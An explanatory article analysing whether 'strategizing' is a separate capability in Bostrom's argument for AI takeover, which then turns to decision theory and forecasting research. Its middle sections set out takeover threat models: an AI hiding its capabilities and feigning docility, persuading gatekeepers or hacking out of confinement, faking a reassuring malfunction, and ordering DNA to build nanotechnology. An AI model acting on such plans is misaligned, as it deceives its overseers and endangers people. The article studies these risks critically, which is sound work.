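# Strategizing as a distinct capability in arguments about AI takeover

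## Strategizing in arguments about AI takeover

In writing on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), strategizing means choosing and revising a course of action to reach a distant goal against intelligent opposition. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced this use of the word in *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014). He lists six "cognitive superpowers" that could let a machine take control of the world: strategizing, intelligence amplification, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Strategizing may be a distinct ability, or it may be a label for several abilities that a system could have in very different degrees. The answer affects how strong the takeover argument is and what people should look for in a new system before trusting it.

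### The takeover argument

Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, breaks Bostrom's argument into short propositions before criticizing it. The argument is roughly that researchers build a machine that can improve its own design. Greater intelligence helps with almost any goal, so the machine has a reason to improve itself whatever its developers asked of it. If improvements do not become much harder to find, its intelligence rises very fast (Bostrom's "intelligence explosion"), and it gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to achieve complete world domination. Its goals probably do not match human ones, and it shapes the future to suit its own.

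Speed matters here, and Bostrom models it with a simple equation. *I* is intelligence, *O* is the effort going into raising it ("optimization power"), and *R* is the resistance to that effort ("recalcitrance"):

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

If the machine's contribution to improving itself grows in proportion to its intelligence, then optimization power is *O* = α*I* + β, where β is the contribution of human researchers. If recalcitrance *R*, the difficulty of making improvements, stays constant, *I* grows exponentially. Benthall replies that *R* may rise too. If it also increases linearly with *I*, perhaps because the easy discoveries are made first, intelligence eventually grows at a roughly constant rate, which gives rivals a chance to keep up.

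An argument that AI could take over also has to explain why a very intelligent program, which starts out as software on somebody else's computer, would get its way when billions of people don't want it to. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map on the website of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, states as a separate premise that the machine is able, both intellectually and physically, to take control of everything on Earth that it could use, people included. Strategizing enters the argument in the support for this premise, which comes from the sixth chapter of Bostrom's book.

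Bostrom's machine is an abstraction, but researchers can now test strategic ability in real systems, most of which come from a few training methods. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and shifts toward the actions that earned more. In self-play, a game-playing program learns this way against copies or earlier versions of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. A program trained by self-play may plan very well against an opponent within the rules of one game but have no information about anything outside that game. Language models have much broader knowledge of the world, though most of it comes from text.

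### Bostrom's six superpowers

Bostrom uses a list because he thinks the usual measures of intelligence wouldn't show what a very advanced AI could do. An AI with an IQ of 6,455, for example, might just have a bundle of special-purpose tricks for intelligence tests. He therefore asks which tasks would matter to a system trying to gain control, and what skills each one requires. A system that is good enough at one of these tasks has the corresponding superpower.

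| Superpower | Skills | Use in a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Programming AI, research on enhancing cognition, improving how groups form beliefs | Raising the system's own intelligence |
| Strategizing | Strategic planning, forecasting, prioritizing, analysis that improves the odds of reaching a distant goal | Achieving distant goals; overcoming intelligent opposition |
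| Social manipulation | Social and psychological modelling, manipulation, persuasion | Recruiting human helpers; talking gatekeepers into releasing a confined AI; swaying states and organizations |
| Hacking | Finding and exploiting security flaws | Taking computing power and money; escaping confinement; hijacking infrastructure or military robots |
| Technology research | Designing and modelling advanced technologies, such as biotechnology and nanotechnology | Military force, surveillance, automated space colonization |
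| Economic productivity | Whatever skills make intellectual work pay | Wealth to spend on influence, services and hardware |

The strategizing row is odd. Hacking gets the system computers and money, and technology research gets it weapons, but strategizing gets it "distant goals", meaning whatever it was already pursuing. The row describes success in very general terms and then lists some things that contribute to it.

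Bostrom's account of strategizing also leaves out social and psychological modelling, which he lists under social manipulation. Overcoming an intelligent opponent usually requires guessing what the opponent will do, so one of the two uses he assigns to strategizing depends on a skill he lists separately. *Superintelligence Safety* (2019), which treats the control of superintelligent systems as a requirements engineering problem, lists strategic planning, forecasting, psychological modelling and hacking in a single sentence, and its summary loses little by not grouping them.

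Benthall goes further and treats prediction as a common ingredient, since hacking partly involves predicting computer networks and social manipulation partly involves predicting people. Bostrom already lists forecasting as a strategizing skill. If Benthall is right, several of the superpowers share at least one component, and a system that got better at prediction would improve at all of them to some extent. That is still far from showing that they are one ability, because predicting a network and predicting a finance minister might have very little in common in practice.

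### The standard for a superpower

For Bostrom, a system excels at strategizing, social manipulation or hacking if its skill is high relative to that of its strategic rivals, the people it wants to influence, or computer security experts, respectively. For intelligence amplification, technology research and economic productivity, he explicitly sets a stricter test, requiring the system to substantially exceed the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilization. He then concludes that only one agent at a time can hold any particular superpower, which clearly follows only if the stricter test applies to all six. Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on the book, applies it to all six in her guide to the chapter, *Superintelligence 8* (2014).

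On that reading, a strategizing superpower is the ability to outplan all general staffs, intelligence agencies, companies and other AI systems combined. "Superhuman" is a much weaker term, meaning that a program beats the best humans at a stated task under stated conditions. A program might be superhuman at war games without having any superpower.

It is not obvious what a group's combined ability at strategy amounts to. Economic output adds up across people, but a thousand mediocre plans do not add up to a good one. Still, a thousand opponents can pool what they know, monitor different areas, and catch an error that any one of them would have missed. How good at strategy an AI would have to be to defeat them therefore depends on how well they coordinate, which depends more on their institutions than on anyone's intelligence.

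Bostrom makes a related point about what happens with no opposition at all. He defines a threshold (the "wise-singleton sustainability threshold") above which a patient system, alert to existential risks and without rivals, could go on to settle a large part of the accessible universe. He thinks present-day humanity already has the technology and intelligence for this. What it lacks is unity and patience. Without opponents, then, a modest planner gets almost everything in the end simply by going slowly and checking each step, and how brilliant it is hardly matters. Strategic skill earns its place among the superpowers because somebody is trying to stop you. (The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom Grace quotes, doubts that a large gain in intelligence has to bring a correspondingly large gain in power.)

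### Acquiring the missing powers

Bostrom says it is not clear whether a system could have some of the six superpowers for a significant time without the rest. He can imagine a very large collective of humanlike minds that has the economic productivity superpower but not the strategizing one. He can also imagine a specialized engineering AI that designs molecular machinery and is hopeless at everything else, though he has doubts about this case because interpreting what users want and dealing with unexpected faults may require a wide range of abilities. Any single superpower seems to him "AI-complete", meaning roughly as hard to build as general human-level intelligence.

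The question worries Bostrom less because of what he calls indirect reach, an idea from an earlier chapter that Grace summarizes in *Superintelligence 5* (2014). A mind could be superintelligent by being very fast, by being a large and well-organized collective, or by having higher-quality thoughts. These forms differ in the tasks they can do straight away, which is their direct reach. But each could eventually create the others, so their indirect reach is the same.

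In chapter 6, Bostrom applies the same reasoning to skills. A system that excels at AI research can program itself to have the social skills it lacks. A system that excels at strategizing has to work through people, and might arrange for human programmers and computer scientists to concentrate on making it more intelligent. Bostrom also considers strategizing and social manipulation together enough for a system to acquire the remaining skills.

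The takeover argument can still hold even if strategic ability is separable from other abilities, provided the system acquires it before having to use it. This condition is more demanding than it seems, because it takes strategic skill to gain a missing power while people are trying to prevent it. A machine with every superpower except strategizing would have to do this despite being poor at planning. Bostrom's scenario avoids this difficulty by placing the growth inside the laboratory, where the developers want the system to improve and help it do so.

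There are also doubts about the mechanism. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who holds that intelligence is just a name for being better at many mental tasks by using many good mental modules, so "there's no one place to improve it". Hanson is arguing against the idea that one project could race ahead of the rest of the world, but his view, if correct, also weakens the case for indirect reach. Excellence at writing AI programs would not easily produce political judgment, because someone or something would still have to build the module for it.

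Benthall's objection concerns prediction specifically. He models a predicting agent with Bayes' rule, under which the agent updates the probability of a hypothesis *H* on seeing data *D*:

$$P(H|D) = \frac{P(D|H)\,P(H)}{P(D)}$$

He finds four things that such an agent could improve. It could compute the formula more accurately, until the computation is exact. It could compute faster, up to the limit of its hardware. Changing its prior, the probabilities it starts from, does not help, because it has no grounds for preferring another prior until it has seen some data. It could also get better data, but it cannot do this by working on itself, because it has to interact with whatever it wants to predict.

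The ceilings on accuracy and speed are less reassuring than they sound, because real systems may sit far below them, and there could be a great deal of room to grow. The point about data seems stronger. It does not refute Bostrom, whose machine gets onto the internet and can collect as much as it likes there, and Benthall himself says that his argument is not decisive. But it does put a price on one of the ingredients of strategizing: a system cannot become a good forecaster of people and governments purely by rewriting its own code. (The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman press a neighbouring doubt, about how much anyone gains from long-range plans when the distant future is so hard to predict.)

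### Where strategizing does its work

Bostrom's takeover scenario has four phases. In the pre-criticality phase, scientists build a seed AI, an early system that can improve itself, but they still make most of the improvements. The second phase, recursive self-improvement, starts once the system is better at AI design than they are. It gains the intelligence amplification superpower and uses it to develop the other five superpowers. The third phase is covert preparation. In the last phase, overt implementation, the system is strong enough to drop the secrecy, and it may begin with a strike against humans and against any machines that could oppose it.

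In the covert preparation phase, the system uses what Bostrom calls its strategizing superpower to devise a robust plan for achieving its long-term goals. The plan may include hiding how capable it has become and acting cooperative and docile. The system then uses its other superpowers to carry out the plan. If it is on an isolated computer, it can persuade its gatekeepers to give it an internet connection or hack its way out. It can earn or steal money to buy computing power. For physical work, it can take over robots and automated laboratories, or persuade and pay people to do it. The system needs strategizing to decide which of these to attempt and in what order, how much risk of exposure each one is worth, and when hiding is no longer useful.

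Bostrom calls the switch from docility to open action the treacherous turn. In the extract *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, he warns against reading it too narrowly as playing nice now in order to strike later. An AI might calculate that if its programmers shut it down, they will build a successor with similar goals. It could then choose to malfunction in an interesting or reassuring way, so that the engineers who examine the failure believe they have learned something and trust the next system more. This is strategizing in a very full sense, because the machine has to forecast what the laboratory will build next, model how engineers reason after an accident, and think of the unusual idea of using its own breakdown to advance its goals.

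Another of his examples requires much less strategizing. An AI with the goal of making the project's sponsor happy behaves well while that is the best way to achieve its goal. It then becomes intelligent enough to realize that putting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better. This turn does not require years of scheming, although the AI might conceal its new idea until it was strong enough to act on it.

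Bostrom adds that it would be hubristic to think humans could anticipate every such consideration, especially with an AI that has attained a strategizing superpower. He also stipulates that the AI will not adopt a plan so stupid that present-day humans can foresee how it would fail. Both remarks are fair about an agent that already has the superpower, but they make the scenario hard to argue with, because if a critic shows that a plan is unworkable, the stipulation implies that the AI would not adopt it. The remarks also give no reason to think that a system could acquire the superpower.

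The most concrete takeover story in Bostrom's book requires little strategizing. Bostrom takes it from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. A machine solves protein folding well enough to design useful DNA sequences, emails them to laboratories that synthesize DNA to order, and finds one person it can pay, blackmail or fool into mixing the vials. The mixture forms a primitive nanotechnological system, which the machine uses to build better ones. Bostrom attributes the hard steps to technology research and says the strategizing behind the plan is only human level, because a human thought of it. One could answer that thinking of a plan is the easy part, and that keeping it on course while customs officers, suppliers and suspicious colleagues do unexpected things would take more strategizing than the story shows. Still, by Bostrom's account, a big enough lead in technology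 would let a system win with ordinary planning.

Some of a superintelligence's advantage in seizing power would come from its structure rather than from skill. Bostrom observes that human groups on the verge of seizing power tend to hesitate, partly because revolutions so often fail to deliver what their leaders promised, and partly because the conspirators fear one another. In a group of a hundred, sixty members can push out the other forty, and then thirty-five of the sixty can push out the remaining twenty-five. A superintelligence might see its position more clearly than a human junta would, which is a matter of strategizing. But a single unified agent has no co-conspirators to fear, regardless of how intelligent it is.

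### Strategy in other accounts of dangerous AI

Before 2014, arguments about AI takeover mostly didn't treat strategizing as separate from intelligence. Yudkowsky's chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) uses intelligence to cover all such abilities. He complains that people associate the word with book learning and overlook that charm and persuasiveness also come from the brain. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), likewise treat intelligence as a capacity to achieve goals across many domains. On that kind of definition, strategizing is the use of intelligence to pursue a distant goal against opposition.

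Yudkowsky still holds this view in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), written with Nate Soares. The book divides intelligence into prediction, or working out what will happen, and steering, or finding actions that lead to a chosen outcome. Strategizing requires both, but both are also used for other tasks, so on this account it is part of general intelligence rather than a separate capability.

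Kaj Sotala, by contrast, argues in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018) that a system could cause a catastrophe without being able to conquer the world, and that a smaller lead, perhaps resting on a single very strong capability, could be enough. On this view, strategizing is one of several capabilities that could make a system dangerous, and it is not a necessary one. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) similarly discusses superhuman persuasion as a worry in its own right, and cites a remark by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that he expects AI to be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence. If Altman is right, one of the superpowers, or at least a superhuman version of one, would arrive before the rest.

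Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) treats strategizing as a combination of properties. Carlsmith calls intelligence a "loose cluster of abilities" and says that little will rest on the term. His argument requires a system with three more specific properties. First, it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, and his candidates include business, military and political strategy. Second, it has agentic planning, which means that it makes and executes plans toward objectives using a model of the world. Third, it has strategic awareness, which means that this model represents with reasonable accuracy what would follow from gaining and keeping power over humans. A system can have some of these properties without the others; for example, it might know what control over its own servers would be worth but be bad at getting it.

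*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane et al., 2023), which was written with testing in mind, lists political strategy and long-horizon planning as separate dangerous capabilities, alongside others such as deception and persuasion. Long-horizon planning means making plans with many dependent steps and adapting them to obstacles or adversaries. Political strategy covers the planning and social modelling needed to gain and use influence among many actors. The list thus splits Bostrom's single row for strategizing in two, and it places the modelling of other people under strategy, where Bostrom had left it to social manipulation. An evaluator using this list could find that a model is strong in one of the two capabilities and weak in the other, which Bostrom's table cannot record.

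## What it would mean for strategy to be a separate skill

Someone who calls strategizing a distinct capability could be making any of four claims:

- Strategizing is a useful category of tasks. People can tell which tasks belong in it, and grouping them helps with some purpose, such as deciding what to test.
- Strategizing is a separate factor in test scores. Those who do well at one strategic task tend to do well at others, more than their general ability would predict.
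- Strategizing can be superhuman while other abilities are not. A system could outplan the best human strategists and still be mediocre at chemistry or programming.
- Developers can train strategizing on its own. Some course of training improves it and leaves other abilities roughly where they were.

The claim that strategizing is a useful category is the weakest of these, and it implies none of the others. Running a restaurant is also a useful category for someone hiring a manager, and it involves cooking, buying, bookkeeping and handling staff. But scores on these skills might rise together only because some people are capable at most things, in which case there is no separate factor for running restaurants. Perhaps nobody can be excellent at running a restaurant while being terrible with numbers and with people. And the only way to teach it may be to teach the component skills, which the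 student can then use in other work.

Bostrom's table of superpowers is a list of tasks, so it supports only the claim about categories, and people with other purposes draw up other lists. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides general intelligence into ten faculties taken from psychology and neuroscience, and strategizing is not among them. A strategist would need planning, which the paper puts under "executive functions" next to inhibition and cognitive flexibility, and the ability to deal with other people, which it puts under social cognition and treats as a composite of several faculties. The paper also sorts abilities by what a system accomplishes, not how, so two of its faculties could depend on the same machinery inside a particular system.

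The stronger claims do not imply one another either. A chess program can be superhuman at chess and unable to do anything else, whether or not chess skill is a separate factor in human ability. An ability that developers can train on its own might stop improving well below the level of the best humans.

They also call for different evidence. The kind of profile that Burnell and colleagues propose could show whether a system is superhuman at only one thing. They would give the system and a sample of people the same tasks, then report the percentage of people it outperforms on each faculty. But their sample represents adults with at least an upper secondary education, so a system at the 99th percentile for planning could still be far worse at it than a good general.

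*Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures*, a paper on how to divide a mental process into parts, gives a criterion that can be applied to training. Two parts are separately modifiable if one influence changes only the first and another changes only the second. Meeting this criterion in AI would require one kind of training that improves strategy but not programming, and another that improves programming but not strategy. Finding only one of these would be much weaker evidence, because the ability that did not change may just be harder to change. The choice of measure also matters. A win rate in a strategy game is a composite measure, which reflects several abilities, so a rise in it does not show which of them improved.

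### Which claims the takeover argument needs

Bostrom's main scenario needs only the claim about categories. The machine has all six superpowers by the time it starts its covert preparation, so the scenario works whether its strategic skill is a separate ability or a by-product of general intelligence. If anything, the scenario is easier to believe if abilities rise together, because then nobody has to build strategic skill on purpose and the system is unlikely to remain without it.

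Bostrom's alternative route, which starts from strategizing alone, needs the stronger assumption that a system can be superhuman at strategizing while it still lacks other powers. Kaj Sotala's suggestion that a single very strong capability might be enough for a catastrophe needs the same assumption if that capability is strategy.

The takeover argument does not depend on strategizing being trainable on its own, because a self-improving machine that was bad at strategy could fix this by getting better at everything. Developers who hope to build a system that is excellent at chemistry but bad at outmanoeuvring its overseers do need strategizing to be separately trainable.

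*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018) argues that Bostrom reaches his conclusion by switching between three meanings of intelligence: the ability to do nearly all the cognitive tasks that humans can do, a quantity on a single scale, and skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. The argument for explosive growth relies on the single scale, because the growth equation has only one variable for intelligence. The claim that a machine would acquire all six superpowers relies on the broad ability to do human cognitive tasks. A machine with bizarre goals is most plausible if intelligence means skill at prediction and planning, which is also the meaning closest to strategizing. The critic thinks it highly unlikely that a system with this skill alone would gain all the superpowers, because using language, persuading people and doing science require much more.

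One commenter replied that an AI could improve itself on several variables at once, and that a few features of the mind might account for nearly all human reasoning ability. This seems a fair answer about self-improvement, although the exponential curve no longer follows without a single variable. It is a weaker answer for the route that begins with strategizing, where the system has to recruit its helpers before it has improved at anything else. Bostrom seems to recognize this difficulty, since his other combination of starting powers pairs strategizing with social manipulation.

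### A formula for choosing a plan

Decision theory has a standard account of what it means to choose well against an opponent, and it gives a way of taking strategizing apart. Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, set out a version in which the planner assigns probabilities to what the opponent will do. (Classical game theory usually assumes instead that the opponent is perfectly rational and that each side knows what the other believes.) If the opponent sees the plan and then responds, the best plan *d*\* is

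$$d^* = \arg\max_{d \in D} \sum_{a} \sum_{s} p(a \mid d)\; p(s \mid d, a)\; u(d, a, s)$$

Here *D* is the set of plans under consideration, *a* is the opponent's response, *s* is the outcome, and *u* is the value of the result to the planner. For each plan, the planner multiplies the probability of each combination of response and outcome by its value and adds up the products. The planner then chooses the plan with the highest total.

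Forecasting supplies *p*(*s* | *d*, *a*), the conditional probability of an outcome given the plan and the response. The outcomes may concern markets, weather, elections or anything else the plan depends on, so estimating even this one term could require several unrelated kinds of knowledge. *Superintelligence 8* lists as an open question whether one could get agents that are good at predicting economies but not astronomical events.

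Opponent modelling supplies *p*(*a* | *d*), the probability of each response given the plan. Banks and colleagues consider these probabilities the hardest quantity to obtain in practice, whereas conventional risk analysis can handle the outcomes. Their example is asking the boss for a raise, which goes badly if the employee is wrong about what the boss values.

Search supplies the set *D* and does the comparing. The formula cannot select a plan that nobody has thought of.

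This division is not clean. To estimate *p*(*a* | *d*), Banks and colleagues have the planner guess at the opponent's values and beliefs, solve the opponent's decision problem for many such guesses, and count how often each response comes out best. Opponent modelling done this way includes forecasting and search from the opponent's position, and a planner who is bad at search tends to misjudge an opponent who is good at it. But with a long enough record of past dealings, the planner can instead count what the opponent usually does, which takes almost no search.

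### Three plans and a rival

Suppose a company wants to enter a market that a rival dominates. The rival can contest the entry, perhaps by cutting prices, or accommodate it. The company has three plans. Plan A is the most ambitious, and its payoff also depends on an outside event with a probability of 0.5, such as a regulator's approval.

| Plan | Payoff if the rival contests | Payoff if the rival accommodates | True chance that the rival contests | Expected value |
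|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −10 | 20 with the event, 0 without it | 0.6 | −2 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 0.2 | 2.6 |
| C | 2 | 6 | 0.5 | 4 |

Plan A is worth 0.6 × (−10) + 0.4 × (0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0) = −2. The company should choose C, which is worth 4.

If its search is poor and it never thinks of C, it chooses B and gets 2.6, so the failure costs 1.4.

Now suppose the company thinks of all three plans but believes the rival has only a 0.2 chance of contesting each of them, missing that a bigger threat provokes a stronger reaction. Plan A then appears to be worth 6 and C 5.2, while B is still worth 2.6. The company chooses A, which is really worth −2, and the mistake leaves it 6 worse off.

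A forecasting error does no harm here. If the company thinks the outside event has a probability of 0.8, A appears to be worth 0.4, still far less than C. Even if the company were certain the event would happen, A would appear to be worth only 2, so a perfect forecast of what regulators will do would earn it nothing extra.

Forecasting can matter as much as opponent modelling, because an error in each can be harmless alone but harmful together. Suppose the company makes a smaller error about the rival, putting the chance that the rival contests plan A at 0.4 and getting the other two chances right. With a correct forecast of the event, A appears to be worth 2 and the company still chooses C. But if the company also puts the chance of the event too high, at 0.8, A appears to be worth 5.6, so the company chooses A and loses 6, as much as it lost from the worst error above.

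Better search can even lead to a worse result. A company that puts the chance of a contest at 0.2 for every plan, but never thinks of plan A, chooses C and does as well as possible. If it also thought of A, it would choose A and do worse by 6.

The value of improving one part of strategy depends on how good the others are. This would be true even if forecasting, opponent modelling and search were separate abilities that developers could train and test one at a time. Adding up a system's scores on the three would therefore not measure its skill at strategy.

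Something similar happens in model-based reinforcement learning, where a system learns to predict the consequences of its actions and plans with those predictions. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, found that better predictions of the next step did not always go with better control. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, explain how this can happen. An agent may seek out the few situations where an accurate model is wrong, because the model is too optimistic about them. Or it may act in ways that never expose an inaccurate model's errors, as the company does when it overrates the regulator and chooses C anyway.

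Looking further ahead has the same drawback. *HaM-World* (2026) describes a planner that normally looks six steps ahead, and an experiment that changed only this number and kept the predictive model the same. On all four tasks, the best setting was between 6 and 14 steps. At 20 steps, performance was better than at six on one task, balancing a pole on a cart, but 8.8 to 85.8 percent worse on the other three. Prediction errors had compounded, and planning took three to five times as much computation. These tasks have no opponent, so they show only how search depends on forecasting. With an opponent, the planner would also have to predict the opponent's moves, and those predictions could be wrong too.

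### What the formula leaves out

The value *u* is an input to the formula, and Banks and colleagues assume that the planner knows its own values, at least approximately. Bostrom counts prioritizing as part of strategizing, and deciding which goals to put first can change which plan is best. If the company in the example will go bankrupt unless it makes 20, only plan A is worth considering, even though it succeeds just one time in five.

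The formula also describes a single choice, while strategists have to decide when to revise a plan. Banks and colleagues partly deal with this by adding another move, so the defender acts, the attacker responds, and the defender sees the result and acts again. This works only for situations the planner listed in advance, and it does not help the planner tell whether a setback is bad luck or a sign that their whole understanding of the situation is wrong. Writers on military command usually leave that to judgement. The planner in *HaM-World* avoids much of the problem by making a new plan after every step. This is easy in a simulation, but a government that did it would exhaust its officials and confuse its allies.

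Finally, somebody has to carry out the plan. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested this separately by giving language models both the plan and all the knowledge they needed. Each model had a list of common words, each paired with a number. At every turn it received a word, looked up the number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step. When they had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even the best model in this test got fewer than half of its sequences entirely right by turn 15. Seeing their own earlier mistakes also made the models more likely to make new ones.

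Models trained to reason before answering did not have this last problem, and they lasted far longer. GPT-5 managed more than 2,100 steps in a single turn, and the next best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, managed 432. Both date from 2025, and the exact numbers matter less than how sensitive they are to small errors. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and a single error ruins the task, then the length of task it can complete with probability *s* is

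$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

A system that gets each step right 99 percent of the time has an even chance of completing a plan of about 69 steps. At 99.9 percent, the plan can have about 693 steps. A system could therefore become much more dangerous without getting any better at choosing plans. The improvement may not come entirely from the model, however. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey that sorts 1,547 papers on long tasks and treats planning and execution as separate categories, describes as unresolved how much of the ability to complete long tasks comes from the model and how much from the software around it.

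The assumption that one error ruins everything is too strict for most work, because people and models can correct their mistakes. It is closer to the truth for a plan that depends on secrecy, like the covert preparation in Bostrom's scenario, where a single slip noticed by an engineer might end the plan.

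## Whether forecasting accuracy carries over from one subject to another

A plan can depend on forecasts about several unrelated subjects. If accuracy carries over between subjects, a system that gets good at forecasting prices will be fairly good at forecasting elections too, and it makes sense to treat forecasting as one component of strategy. Otherwise, forecasting is many separate skills, and a good record on prices is weak evidence of accuracy on elections.

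Saying that accuracy carries over can mean that the same forecasters do best in every subject, even if everyone finds some subjects harder. It can also mean, much more strictly, that a forecaster is about as accurate in one subject as in another. Research on people mostly concerns which forecasters do best. Some recent research on machines reports accuracy separately for each subject, and readers can easily blame the forecaster for low accuracy that is due to the difficulty of the subject.

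### The Brier score and calibration

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes:

$$BS = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Here *p* is the forecast probability, *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and *N* is the number of questions. Lower scores are better.

Suppose Ana and Ben answer the same ten yes-or-no questions, and five of the events happen. Ana gives every event a probability of 0.5, so every forecast is off by 0.5 and her score, the average squared error, is 0.25. Ben gives 0.9 to five events, four of which happen, and 0.1 to the other five, one of which happens. Eight of his forecasts are off by 0.1 and two are off by 0.9, so his score is (8 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.17.

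A forecaster is calibrated if events given a probability of 0.7 happen 70 percent of the time, and likewise for every other probability. On these questions Ana is perfectly calibrated, although her forecasts are useless. Ben is overconfident, since only 80 percent of his 0.9 events happened. With 0.8 and 0.2 instead of 0.9 and 0.1, his score would have improved to 0.16. A common measure of this fault sorts the forecasts into bins by probability and averages the gap between forecast and reality:

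$$ECE = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\bar{p}_b - \bar{y}_b\right|$$

Bin *b* holds *n* forecasts with mean probability *p̄*, and a share *ȳ* of the forecast events happened. Ben's calibration error is 0.1 and Ana's is zero.

A planner needs both knowledge and calibration. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, point out that anyone weighing a probability against downsides needs that probability to be accurate. Someone who always knows which of two events is more likely but overstates both probabilities will still choose bad plans.

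The Brier score also depends on the questions. Anyone who gives a probability of 0.02 to fifty things that almost never happen will get an excellent score. Researchers therefore compare forecasters on the same questions, or try to adjust for difficulty. Several of them now report a rescaled version, the Brier Index:

$$BI = 100\,(1 - \sqrt{BS})$$

Higher is better here. Ana gets 50, a perfect forecaster gets 100, and Ben gets about 59.

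### Superforecasters

The best evidence that people's accuracy carries over from one subject to another comes from four geopolitical forecasting tournaments that the research arm of the US intelligence community sponsored in the early 2010s. Through the Good Judgment Project, thousands of people gave probabilities for questions such as whether the UN General Assembly would recognize a Palestinian state by a certain date. Each year the organizers named the most accurate 2 percent "superforecasters" and put them in teams together.

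Any tournament would have a top 2 percent even if luck alone decided the results, but lucky forecasters should fall back towards the average the following year. *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) reports that the superforecasters became more accurate instead. Working in teams probably helped, because superforecasters shared more information and analysed their mistakes more thoroughly than ordinary teams did. But individual skill also seems to last. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021), a study of two seasons of another geopolitical tournament, describes a growing body of research in which accurate forecasters tend to stay accurate. *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool* (Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho, 2021) reports that past accuracy predicts future accuracy better than intelligence or anything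 else researchers have tried.

The superforecasters included people from law, pharmacy, biochemistry and photography. Mellers and colleagues note that none of them was an expert in every subject the tournament covered, because it had more topics than anyone could master. On the same questions, the superforecasters outperformed US intelligence analysts by roughly 30 percent. An earlier paper by Mellers, described in the Hindustan Times (2026), found that they could distinguish what would happen from what wouldn't 300 days ahead about as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead.

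Still, nearly all of the questions concerned world affairs, and a diligent person could research most of them in the news. Such a record shows that someone good at forecasting a Nigerian election will probably be good at forecasting a Korean missile test, but not that they would be good at forecasting the results of laboratory experiments.

### What the skill consists of

Mellers and colleagues tested whether superforecasters were also better at other tasks requiring judgement. They gave two online surveys to superforecasters, regular forecasters from the same tournaments, and undergraduates with no forecasting experience. The first survey had 173 superforecasters, 75 regular forecasters and 92 undergraduates, and the second had 67, 90 and 186 respectively.

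In one problem, participants had to estimate the chance that an engine part is cracked if a screening device flags it. Ten parts in every 1,000 are cracked, and the device flags nine of them, along with ten of the 990 sound parts. Nine of the nineteen flagged parts are therefore cracked, or about 47 percent. Among superforecasters, 46 percent got within a percentage point of this answer, compared with 19 percent of regular forecasters and 6 percent of undergraduates. When asked to choose the more informative of two medical tests, 77 percent of superforecasters chose correctly, compared with 63 percent of regular forecasters and 54 percent of undergraduates. Superforecasters also gave narrower and more widely separated numerical meanings to phrases such as "almost certain" and "almost impossible".

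The superforecasters were best or tied for best on every task. But those who got a probability problem wrong were mostly as far off as everyone else, so the superforecasters' advantage was that more of them knew the right method.

The paper concludes that good judgement may be more unified than people had supposed, but the evidence for this is mixed. Correlations between the different kinds of task were low, ranging from 0.08 to 0.39 and averaging 0.20. A composite of all the tasks correlated better with being a superforecaster, at 0.46 in the first survey and 0.60 in the second, and correcting for unreliable measurement raised these figures to 0.73 and 0.84. The correction is this large because scores on the tasks in the composite correlated so weakly with one another (the first survey's figures imply a reliability of only about 0.4). It treats the weak correlations as noise, but the tasks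 may correlate weakly because they measure different skills, and the study was meant to find out whether they do.

Superforecasting takes more than intelligence. In the tournaments, the correlation between accuracy and scores on a standard test of abstract reasoning was only 0.23, so the scores accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in accuracy.

*The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, a paper from a team led by the psychologist Mark Himmelstein, presents a one-hour test that explains 75 percent of the variance in people's accuracy in forecasting a wide variety of events. Sensitivity to base rates (how often a kind of event usually happens) and skill at updating with Bayes' rule both predict accuracy even after controlling for general intelligence. The top fifth of test takers forecast about as accurately as previously identified superforecasters.

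The 75 percent figure is less surprising given that the test includes real forecasting questions, and people who are good at some forecasting questions are good at others. Robert de Neufville, who took part in the original tournaments, writes in his newsletter Telling the Future that the paper's test explains more than 60 percent of the variance, and that the cognitive tasks without the forecasting questions explain roughly 40 percent. These tasks include extending a pattern and recognizing that 9 in 100 is smaller than 1 in 10.

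None of these abilities is tied to a subject, which would explain why accuracy carries over as well as it does. Somebody who habitually asks how often incumbents win can also ask how often drug trials succeed. But de Neufville adds that the test is better at identifying the worst forecasters than the best. Knowing how to handle probabilities may make a person competent, while further skill may come from effort and knowledge. Mellers and colleagues cite the number of questions superforecasters attempted and how often they updated their forecasts as evidence that they tried harder.

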